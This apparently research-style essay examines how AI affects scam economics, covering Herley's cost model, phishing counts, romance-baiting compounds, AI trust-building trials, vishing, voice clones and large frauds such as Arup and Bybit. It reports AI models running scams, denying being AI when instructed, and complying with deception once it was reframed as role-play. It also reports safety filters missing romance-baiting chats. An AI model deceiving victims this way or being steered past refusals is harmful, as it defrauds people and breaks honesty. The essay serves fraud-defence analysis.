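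Lower follow-up costs also help unusual scams, which work on fewer people. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer profitably pursues 34% of viable targets when one story works on all of them. If 20 stories each work on a different twentieth of those people, the share falls to 2%. Cutting the follow-up cost to a twentieth would bring it back to about 34%, because the point at which pursuing more people stops being profitable depends on the follow-up cost relative to the density of viable targets.

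AI may not remove all of the follow-up cost. Suppose the AI talks to everyone for 20 cents each, but one in 20 of those who never pay gets far enough to need a human, at a further cost of $20. The average follow-up cost is then $1.20, and the scammer needs one victim in about 1,670 people instead of one in 10,000. If many scammers lower their costs at the same time, they will also compete for the same victims, which will reduce the density of victims for all of them.

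Cheap follow-up also weakens scam-baiting, a defence in which people deliberately waste scammers' time. Herley's model suggests that enough scam-baiters could make a scam unprofitable, because real victims would be a smaller share of those who reply. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) looks at using AI agents for this. But if the scammer uses AI too, a conversation that once cost $20 of a person's time might cost only 20 cents.

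Some of these conditions are already in place. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether language models would play a dishonest seller in an online marketplace who asks for money in advance. Models ran the scam when given only a plain description of it, so a criminal may not need a special trick to get past their safeguards. Models also played the buyers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the scam would work on people.

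There is less evidence that scammers have handed over whole conversations to AI. One scammer in *Victim as a Service* seems to have accidentally pasted into the chat a prompt asking a language model to improve a sentence about sincere ways of communicating. That scammer was using AI to edit messages and was still spending time on each target.

At least one AI company treats low cost as a sign of danger in AI-run scams. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Meta's safety framework includes a scenario in which AI runs romance-baiting and similar scams from start to finish for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". The scenario doesn't require the AI to deceive people better than human scammers do.

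### More crude lures, or better ones

Cheaper follow-up raises the profit from every story, but not equally. Here are the two invented stories again, with a third that is both absurd and badly chosen:

| Story | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at $0.20 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 60 | −$78,800 | $118,012 |
| Absurd | 500 | 40 | $70,800 | $79,908 |
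| Absurd and badly chosen | 500 | 4 | −$1,920 | $7,901 |

The absurd story earns 13% more than before from the same number of victims, but the plausible story now earns the most. The two are equally profitable when each wasted reply costs $4.22. Below that cost, a scammer who used to benefit from an unconvincing email earns more with a convincing one. The worst story, which no scammer would have used at $20 per wasted reply, now makes a small profit.

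So incompetent scammers who used to lose money can stay in business, while competent ones have a reason to improve their lures. In this example, each competent scammer who switches from the absurd story to the plausible one adds 20 victims, while each incompetent scammer with a badly chosen story adds only four. The incompetent scammers would add more victims in total only if more than five of them joined for every competent one who switched.

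In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath also expect better lures. Attackers used to choose between cheap mass emails that rarely worked and expensive personal ones that often did. They estimate that automating the whole process with GPT-4-era language models cut its cost by more than 95%, which would make personal emails affordable for everyone.

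If Herley is right, AI could even hurt scammers who use it only to polish their emails. Dark Reading, a security news site, asks whether generative AI helps such scammers at all when the scam is meant to be obvious. A fluent letter about a Nigerian fortune might attract more people who are wary, and each would cost the scammer $20 if a person still had to answer them.

In business email compromise, most first messages are crude but not absurd. Microsoft (2026) counted about 10.7 million attempts in the first quarter of 2026. Of these, 82–84% opened with a generic question such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 9–10% asked straight away for a payment or a document. A generic question takes no skill to write and is unlikely to put anyone off, and the deception begins only after someone replies.

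In Herley's model, a large gain has the same effect as a small cost, so these scammers don't need to repel anyone. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry association that tracks phishing, puts the average wire transfer that such scammers requested at $61,732. If they received that much and each failure cost $20, one victim in about 3,100 replies would be enough to break even. They asked for gift cards more often, though, and those presumably brought in far less. The report also notes a rise in "two-step phishing", in which the attacker sends an ordinary business enquiry and adds the harmful link only after a reply.

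Many real lures are still more crudely written than they need to be. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models grade their AI-written emails and real spear-phishing emails from APWG's archive. The real emails scored 33% for persuasiveness and 51% for natural language, while the AI-written ones scored about 99% and 100%. Models may prefer text written by other models, so these scores may overstate the gap. It's also unclear from the scores whether the senders wrote crudely on purpose, to put off wary readers, or simply wrote badly.

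### Repeated attempts on the same person

Volume also matters because criminals can try the same people again. The 347.6 million pharmacy emails went to 213.8 million different addresses. If each attempt on a person succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A lure that works once in 1,000 attempts would then deceive nearly two-thirds of people after 1,000 attempts each, if everyone were equally vulnerable. The last column below instead assumes that one person in 100 has a 10% chance of falling for each attempt and everyone else is immune, which keeps the average chance at one in 1,000.

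| Attempts per person | Victims if all are equally vulnerable | Victims if only 1% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

Although the average success rate is the same, the two groups end up with very different numbers of victims. Once the criminals have found the vulnerable 1%, further attempts fool nobody new. They can rob the same people again, but only until those people learn or run out of money.

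Moderate differences between people matter much less. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that in an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff, people who had fallen for earlier phishing were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written phishing, even after training. The study's description matches the trial by Bethany and colleagues. If half the population were three times as vulnerable as the other half, with the same average chance of one in 1,000 per attempt, then 1,000 attempts on each person would deceive 59% of people, compared with 63% if everyone were equally vulnerable.

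In the San Diego hospital trial, 56% of staff clicked on a lure at least once, which suggests that people differ moderately in how likely they are to click, rather than that a vulnerable 1% accounts for most clicks. The trial didn't measure payments, which may come from a much smaller group.

A person's vulnerability also changes from day to day. Someone who has ignored a hundred fake delivery messages may believe the next one because they are waiting for a parcel. If such moments come at random, the formula still works, and each new attempt is another chance to reach the person at a vulnerable moment. The formula is less accurate when attempts resemble each other, because a person who has recognised one fake delivery message will probably recognise the next.

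### How much phishing there is

The number of attempts was enormous long before language models. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. If cheap AI text had removed an obstacle to sending, phishing should have grown sharply since 2023, but the main counts conflict on whether it has grown much at all. The APWG figure for 2025 is from its yearly review (APWG, 2026). The other two series are from Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) and two quarterly reports by Microsoft, the later being Microsoft (2026).

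| Source and what it counts | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APWG, phishing websites | 3.76 million (2024) | 3.8 million (2025) | +1% |
| Cybercrime Information Center, phishing attacks | 1.96 million (year to April 2025) | 4.25 million (year to April 2026) | +117% |
| Microsoft, phishing emails detected | 8.3 billion (January–March 2026) | 7.6 billion (April–June 2026) | −8% |

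None of these totals includes every attempt. APWG counts each phishing website as one attack, however many emails link to it. Some email systems also treat phishing messages forwarded to APWG as dangerous and block them. The Cybercrime Information Center's total may partly reflect better reporting, since the number of phishing reports it collected rose by 87%. Microsoft can count only what it detects.

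APWG's count of phishing websites rose from 971,181 in the first quarter of 2026 to 1,069,681 in the second. June 2026 had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023, which had 597,789. The monthly total has therefore not returned to its April 2023 level, despite more than three years of better and cheaper language models.

Growth is clearer outside email. A member company of APWG saw phishing by text message rise 40% and phishing by phone rise 20% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Microsoft reports that malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat service, reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June. Counts of emails and websites would miss much of this growth, as well as any increase in how long scammers talk to each person who responds.

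### How much of it AI writes

The most careful estimate of AI's share of malicious and unwanted email comes from a study that researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks presented at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they trained detectors to recognise AI-written text and ran them on such emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could treat any that the detectors flagged as false alarms and use the error rate to judge the later results.

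By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam but only 14% of the business email compromise messages, even though each successful compromise is worth far more. The 14% figure is probably a better guide to deception for money, because much of the spam is ordinary unwanted advertising rather than fraud.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human ones, but their requests were no more urgent. In a Columbia Engineering news article, the lead author, Hao, concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, without changing their strategy. This goes against the prediction that cheap AI would quickly lead to subtler scams, at least up to April 2025. But the researchers studied the text of the emails, so they would not have seen a change in how scammers handle replies.

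They also found groups of emails that seemed to be reworded versions of one message. Attackers may do this to get past filters and to learn which version gets the most clicks. The idea is older than language models. In 2008, Storm's software varied the text of every email by filling gaps in a template with words from a list, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole message.

Later estimates come from companies that sell protection against phishing, and they differ widely. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI-generated phishing made up less than 5% of the attacks that the training company Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, before a 14-fold increase late in the year. For the same year, ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) quotes a figure of 83%, which the software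 company Kaseya took from other industry research. The companies see different emails and may define "AI-generated" differently, since the term could cover anything from an email with one AI-corrected sentence to one sent without human review.

There is no good estimate of how many scam text messages language models write. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit and found that more than 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Language models could produce that pattern, but so could people working from a shared script, and the researchers could not tell the two apart.

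Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, is particularly concerned about voice cloning. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he says that it has become very cheap and that he expects much more effective impersonation once attackers widely adopt it.

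## Deception that lasts for weeks or happens live

A phishing email works if somebody believes it for about a minute. A romance-baiting scam works only if the victim keeps believing it for weeks while chatting with the scammer every day. A phone scam is much shorter, but the caller has to answer every question within a second or two.

### What a long deception requires

A scammer who poses as a romantic partner has to remember what both sides have said, so as not to mention a sister on Monday and claim to be an only child on Friday. The scammer also needs a believable answer when the victim asks for a video call or suspects a scam. Timing matters too, because replying within two seconds at four in the morning seems odd, and so does never writing first.

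Every day brings another chance of discovery. If the victim sees through the deception with probability q on any given day, the chance that it survives n days is:

(1 − q)^n

If the risk of detection is 1% per day, 93% of deceptions last a week and 55% last 60 days. If it is 5% per day, 70% last a week but only 5% last 60 days. A difference in skill that hardly matters in a short scam can therefore determine whether a long one succeeds. The daily risk probably changes over time, since people tend to excuse small mistakes by someone they have come to trust.

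Scam companies can lower the risk without using better liars. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about posing as a successful woman in the beauty industry. The company chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask about it in detail, so the survivor had less to get wrong. Workers copied many of their replies from scripts. They also dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts, which soon removed those most likely to see through the scam.

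### AI inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficked, and 30 were people in higher positions, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims. They found the insiders through aid groups, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample isn't random.

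The interviews included questions about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages, and write replies to victims. At least three-quarters of the 34 also described synthetic faces or voices, such as face-swapping software for brief video calls.

Fewer than 35% of the insiders described trials that gave the AI a larger role, such as helping one worker write to several victims at once. None reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was price, because trafficked workers still cost less than the models. If so, these companies had not yet benefited from the fall in follow-up costs that can make crude lures profitable.

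In the Myanmar division, 87% of staff made first contact and built trust through repetitive, scripted work by text, so much of the work looks suitable for automation. But the figure covers only one division, and it doesn't measure how much of the difficulty lies in those tasks.

All the insiders described a handover to senior staff. It came when the victim might hesitate, argue or ask for the money back, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. Senior staff had to improvise. They let the victim make a small profit and withdraw it, pressed for larger investments, and invented fees when the victim tried to withdraw more. They also had props, such as fake trading websites. One worker had heard from a team leader that a copy of one cost a little over $200.

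### A seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, wrote the AI's messages, and GPT-4o summarised the conversations. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both partners worked from agendas based on real scam playbooks, but kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic.

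The models would have given themselves away without help, so the researchers built software to support them. Each morning the software prepared instructions containing the persona's life story, the day's goals, a summary of every previous day and the last 20 messages. It split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, and kept the persona offline at night. After a long silence it wrote first, unless the volunteer had already signed off. Much of the memory and timing therefore came from fairly simple programming.

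At the end of the week, 22 volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear about seven times in 1,000 if people trusted both equally). It had a clear lead on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its lead on reliability could be due to chance. The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener".

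On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. When the AI asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human partner asked.

With 22 people, those percentages mean about ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The paper reports the difference as significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps. A standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but p = 0.07 if only three did, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different excuse, so some people may also have just preferred the AI's app.

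The comparison with human scammers is even weaker. The human partners were university employees who chatted as part of their jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and often face violence if they fail. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Ten of the 32 people who started the trial left before the end, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers, and some of them might have been harder to win over.

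The trial doesn't show that an AI can extract money. People install free apps far more readily than they pay, as the Storm spam campaigns showed.

A week is also too short to show that the deception would last. The trial covered 154 days of chat (22 people for seven days each). Even if nobody had seen through the AI, the daily risk of discovery could still be about 2%, in which case only 30% of deceptions would last 60 days. A scam company might not need 60 days, though, if it hands the victim to senior staff as soon as the victim is trusting enough.

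### Doubts and mistakes

The AI made some serious mistakes and recovered from them. It forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself to another a second time, but people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". One volunteer asked the persona whether he was using AI to answer, and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects. The AI evidently didn't need to be perfectly consistent to keep up the deception, at least for a week with someone who liked the persona.

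When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, whereas guessing would have given about 11. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as scam victims often notice the warning signs only afterwards. It may also mean that anyone with a reason to look could have seen the signs fairly easily. But choosing the AI from two partners is much easier than suspecting a single one.

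The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hide that they were AIs, then asked each model directly whether it was one. They asked five versions of the question, 20 times each, and none of the models ever admitted it.

Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues tested three on 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1, and none correctly identified any of them. One filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams. Tax scams contain threats and demands for money, whereas the trust-building stage of romance baiting consists of kind messages that would be harmless in another context. Writing those messages mainly requires a model to be pleasant to talk to, which developers already train it to be.

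### Lies that people can check

An experiment with quiz questions more cleanly compares how well AI and people persuade someone of something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

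Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. People who took the quiz alone answered wrongly about 30% of the time. Compared with that group, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human persuaders, who had a financial incentive.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Over all questions, it started about 13 points ahead and lost about one point per question, which would leave a lead of roughly four points by the tenth. The decline was steepest when Claude argued for wrong answers. Once quiz takers had firmly rejected one of its false claims, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. For human persuaders, the same experience lowered the rate only from 60.0% to 59.1%, so Claude ended up about as persuasive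 as they were.

In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, the AI's lead over humans on wrong answers was smaller, at 34.7% against 28.2%. The human figure came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a person or the AI.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it sounded more certain. It used more absolute words, such as "completely", and wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. This confidence may work well in a single exchange but become a weakness once the target has caught a mistake.

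In the quiz, the AI's lead shrank with time, while the week of friendly chat ended with more trust in the AI than in the human. The two experiments measured different things, but the contrast may partly reflect how easily people could check what they were told. About half of what Claude argued in the quiz was false, and people often knew enough to notice. The WhatsApp partner talked about hobbies and feelings, which the volunteers couldn't easily check, and made only one request. Romance-baiting works in much the same way. When victims eventually check something, such as whether they can withdraw their profits, the scammers often pay out real money.

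### AI on the phone

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, used commercial services to build an AI caller for vishing (phishing by voice). One service transcribed the other person's speech, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a reply, and another service read it aloud in a ready-made voice. Speed mattered almost as much as wording, because a long pause would have revealed that the caller was a machine. GPT-4-Turbo refused when the researchers told it outright to deceive someone, but cooperated when they asked it to play a character who needed the information.

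The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants played employees of an invented company who had access to confidential information. The researchers gave one group no warning about phone scams and gave three other groups increasingly explicit warnings. Overall, 52% of participants gave the AI sensitive information. The share was 77% in the group without a warning and 33% in the group with the most explicit one.

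Each success cost the researchers between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning. Multiplying these costs by the success rates gives about $0.38 per call. The strongest warning more than doubled the cost of a success, but the cost was still very low.

A real criminal should expect much lower success rates. The secrets were invented, so the participants had nothing to lose by revealing them, and they had agreed to take part in a call. Many real people don't answer unknown numbers. The trial also had no human caller for comparison, so it shows that a 2024 model could hold such a conversation, but not how it would rank among human scammers. Only 46% of participants found the caller mostly or highly credible. Some of the others may have revealed the information anyway because the role-play seemed to call for it.

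*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) instead had AI agents carry out the actions that common phone scams require, and the agents tried again when the victim supplied wrong information. The paper names as a major limitation that it did not test whether the agents could convince anyone. Neither trial had an AI persuade an unsuspecting person and then take their money.

### Recognising a cloned voice

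A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, often from a short recording. It can fail if the listener notices that it is artificial or thinks the voice is someone else's.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

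A much larger experiment also measured how often people misjudge real voices. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and the clones were made with Sonic 3, a commercial system.

| Real recording paired with | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
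| A different recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a similar speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a similar speaker | 27% |

The 59% is better than it looks, because even two genuine recordings of one person reached only 69%. The clones closed about three-quarters of the gap between a similar stranger's score and the real speaker's.

In 78% of these judgments, however, the listener couldn't name the speaker, whereas a parent who gets a call from a supposed daughter has heard her voice for years. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), an experiment with artificial talking characters, people who knew the cloned speaker often recognised the voice but pointed out how it differed from the real one. A frightened parent on a bad phone line may not listen as carefully as they did. Tang and Groh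 also cite research in which people familiar with a speaker were less likely to think that two real recordings of that speaker came from different people. Such listeners may be used to hearing the voice change, and might put a clone's flaws down to a cold or to crying.

Most phone scams don't require a cloned voice, because the victim has never heard the supposed bank employee before. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested generic synthetic voices reading the openings of scam calls. Twenty-two people listened to 16 clips, half of them read by humans, and classified only 37.5% correctly. That is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the recordings probably misled people. The experiment used only two human readers and two synthetic voices, and the humans may have sounded stiff because they were reading from a script.

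Results vary in other studies of how well people recognize synthetic voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), participants did better than chance with both faces and voices. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that cloned voices sounded as realistic as human recordings. In an earlier study by Mai, described in Nautilus, fake speech fooled people only about 27% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand improved their performance by less than four percentage points. People may have become worse at detecting synthetic voices as the voices improved, but the experiments differ too much to establish a trend.

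There is less evidence about live video. Bhatti and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 studies, which found that people detect deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) too inconsistently to be relied on. Most such experiments use recordings, but a live fake also has to react when someone asks it to turn its head. Criminals have used a deepfake video call to steal a very large sum from a company, but romance scammers seem more cautious. The compounds kept their face-swapped calls brief and sometimes used a human stand-in instead.

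### What scammers ask commercial models to do

AI companies see some of the scams that use their models and publish reports on the notable ones. These cases aren't a representative sample, since the companies choose which to publish and can't see criminals who run open models on their own computers. But the reports do show which tasks criminals hand over to AI.

Most of the tasks scammers give AI are simple. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says that most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved work such as translation, and that scammers were mainly adding AI to methods they already used. In one scheme, the target joined a group chat in which half a dozen "investors" discussed their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation in advance and translated it from Chinese in one block. A few operations went further, pasting a target's messages into ChatGPT and having it answer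 in character.

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam that used Claude to make clumsy English read like a native speaker's. A few months later, Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot on Telegram. According to *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped them write flattering messages to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea. One user uploaded a photo of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him.

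In these cases a person still ran the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scheme it calls "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men and automated part of the conversation. Social media advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers and automated replies continued the flirtation. A scammer posing as a mentor then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victim to pay for a series of "missions", and the scammers invented fees to extract a last large payment. Their own messages suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI considers the targeted advertisements a key reason the scheme attracted people.

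*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for personas, translation and conversation, and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Forging documents used to take some skill, which AI replaced here, but that skill has little to do with conversation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most automated case. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person. The operators had instructed it to deny being automated, avoid requests for video calls and lead each conversation through fixed stages. Their software also tracked users who were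 becoming suspicious. Anthropic says its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, were not involved.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude could not, mainly appearing live on camera and convincing users that the service was genuine. Even they typed little, because a smaller AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

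Users bought coins to keep chatting once they had used up their messages, so the operators never had to persuade anyone to invest their savings. Anthropic doesn't report how much people spent, but each purchase was presumably small compared with what romance-baiting victims lose.

### Where a long scam needs skill

First contact, translation and weeks of friendly chat mostly take patience. Models from 2024 and 2025 could do this work with fairly simple software, and the dating apps show that it can run on a large scale. The conversation has to be pleasant and roughly consistent, but the scammer can apologise for mistakes and abandon anyone who stays suspicious.

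The final stage is harder, because a wary person has to hand over a large sum and may start checking the story. None of these experiments tested an AI at this stage with real money, so the best evidence that it is harder is that scam companies kept their most experienced staff on it. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these trials and may well be able to do it. Live video also still seemed to require a real person in April 2026, but that person needed no special talent for lying.

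This division of labour limits how much automation can increase losses. If AI took over first contact and trust-building in the Myanmar division, about 260 of the 300 jobs would disappear and the scam would be much cheaper to run. But losses would rise only if the senior staff could handle more victims. Ten times as many trusting victims would need ten times as many final conversations, so the company would have to hire more skilled people, use AI for that stage too, or switch to a scheme like the dating apps, which takes small payments and has no final stage.

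## Single deceptions with very large losses

Deceptive skill should matter most, and volume should help least, when an attacker needs to deceive one particular target. A thief who wants to rob a specific cryptocurrency exchange may put it on guard with a clumsy first attempt, and can't move on to another target the way a romance scammer can when a victim becomes suspicious.

### How many tries the attacker gets

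Some attacks allow many tries, because a failure against one target has no effect on the next. Someone who sends fake invoices to 1,000 unconnected companies can fail with 999 of them and still get paid. Other attacks allow only a few tries, because a failure can alert the defender, who then warns staff or blocks the route.

Setting the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to 50% gives the success rate per try, p, that an attacker needs for an even chance of getting through in n independent tries:

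p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

| Tries | Success rate needed per try |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 0.0014% |

Real attackers don't know in advance how many tries they have. Suppose each failure has a probability a of raising an alarm that ends the attack, and the attacker keeps going until either an attempt works or the alarm goes off. The attacker then succeeds with probability:

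p / (p + a(1 − p))

A mediocre deceiver can still have a good chance of succeeding if its failures look innocent, because it can keep trying until one raises the alarm. To have an even chance of succeeding before then, it needs a success rate per attempt of p = a / (1 + a), where a is the probability that a failure raises the alarm. That rate is 50% if every failure raises the alarm, about 9% if one in ten does, and about 1% if one in a hundred does.

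Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S), gave evidence to MPs about an attack in April 2025. He said that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once" (House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). If those people gave an attacker 50,000 independent tries, a success rate of one in 72,000 per try would give an even chance of at least one success. But somebody would report the attempts long before the last one. If one failure in 20 led to an effective alarm, the attacker would need a success rate of nearly 5% for the same chance, more than 3,000 times as high.

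### Fake executives and fake lawyers

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email, apparently from the firm's UK office, about a confidential transaction. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he suspected phishing at first. His doubts ended when he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

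Everyone else on the call was fake, including the chief financial officer. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the criminals had made the fakes from public video and audio. The employee sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Business Insider India reports that he discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters.

The email alone had not convinced him, so better deception clearly made a difference. The quality of the fakes is harder to judge, because executives who only gave instructions could have been recordings, but fakes that answered questions would have been difficult to produce at the time. According to KTVZ, Arup told CNN that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, so the theft seems to have needed little hacking. It did need bank accounts that could receive an average of $5 million each.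 A phone call to headquarters before the first transfer would probably have stopped the theft.

A more recent case looks similar to any one victim, but the alleged criminals had far more tries. In *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses three people of impersonating executives and lawyers to take about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI. No court has convicted the three, and one defendant's lawyers deny the charges (Heaton, *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, 2026).

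*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes an alleged scheme in which a fake chief executive asked someone in accounts for help with a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer then told that person where to send the money. One defendant allegedly played most of the lawyers himself and kept a handwritten script for persuading employees not to talk to their colleagues. So AI changed how the callers looked and sounded, but a person seems to have done much of the talking.

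The indictment refers to thousands of targeted companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, lists six victims, which lost between $2.6 million and $11.5 million each, nearly $32 million in total. If the other victims lost as much on average, the alleged $129 million came from about 24 companies. With at least 2,000 companies targeted, the success rate would be roughly 1% or lower.

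A 1% success rate would be almost useless to an attacker with a single try, but these defendants could allegedly fail about 99 times in 100 and keep trying, because a pet food company in Florida has little reason to share information with a hospital in Missouri. Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that the fakes did not have to be perfect, because the companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment. The low success rate fits that view, since most companies evidently didn't pay.

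The scheme also needed someone who could move the money. Greig reports that another defendant allegedly boasted of having laundered $400 million since 1994.

### A password reset at Marks & Spencer

The attackers got into M&S's systems on 17 April 2025 through impersonation, which Norman called "sophisticated". He said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details. A third party was also involved. An article from King's College London describes something more ordinary, in which the attackers seem to have simply got a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password.

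Both descriptions could be right. Support desks regularly hear from people who have lost their passwords, so the request was routine, and the personal details probably did more to convince the staff than any acting. For the same reason, a failed call might have looked like a mix-up and raised no alarm.

M&S noticed the intruders two days later. It estimated its lost profit at £300 million (about $400 million), though it expected to recover up to half of this through insurance and other measures, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). M&S took no online orders for more than six weeks. Norman put the loss from the missing orders at about £10 million a week, so the first six weeks account for only about £60 million of the total.

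Much of the damage came from M&S shutting down many of its systems to contain the attack and then having to rebuild them slowly. M&S would not say whether it had paid a ransom, so nobody outside knows what the attackers earned, but the company may have lost many times what they gained. The attackers also needed people who could move through a large network and run ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The evidence to MPs gives no sign that they used AI.

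### Deceptions that opened the way for hackers

The attackers who stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 did not have to talk to anyone who worked there. Several Bybit staff had to approve each large transfer, using software from another company, Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports the findings of Safe's investigation. On 4 February the attackers broke into the laptop of a Safe developer, one of very few people with high-level access. The developer had downloaded what seemed to be a stock-investment simulator, "likely" because of social engineering.

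The attackers then altered Safe's software so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. NCC Group explains that when Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, they gave the attackers control of the wallet.

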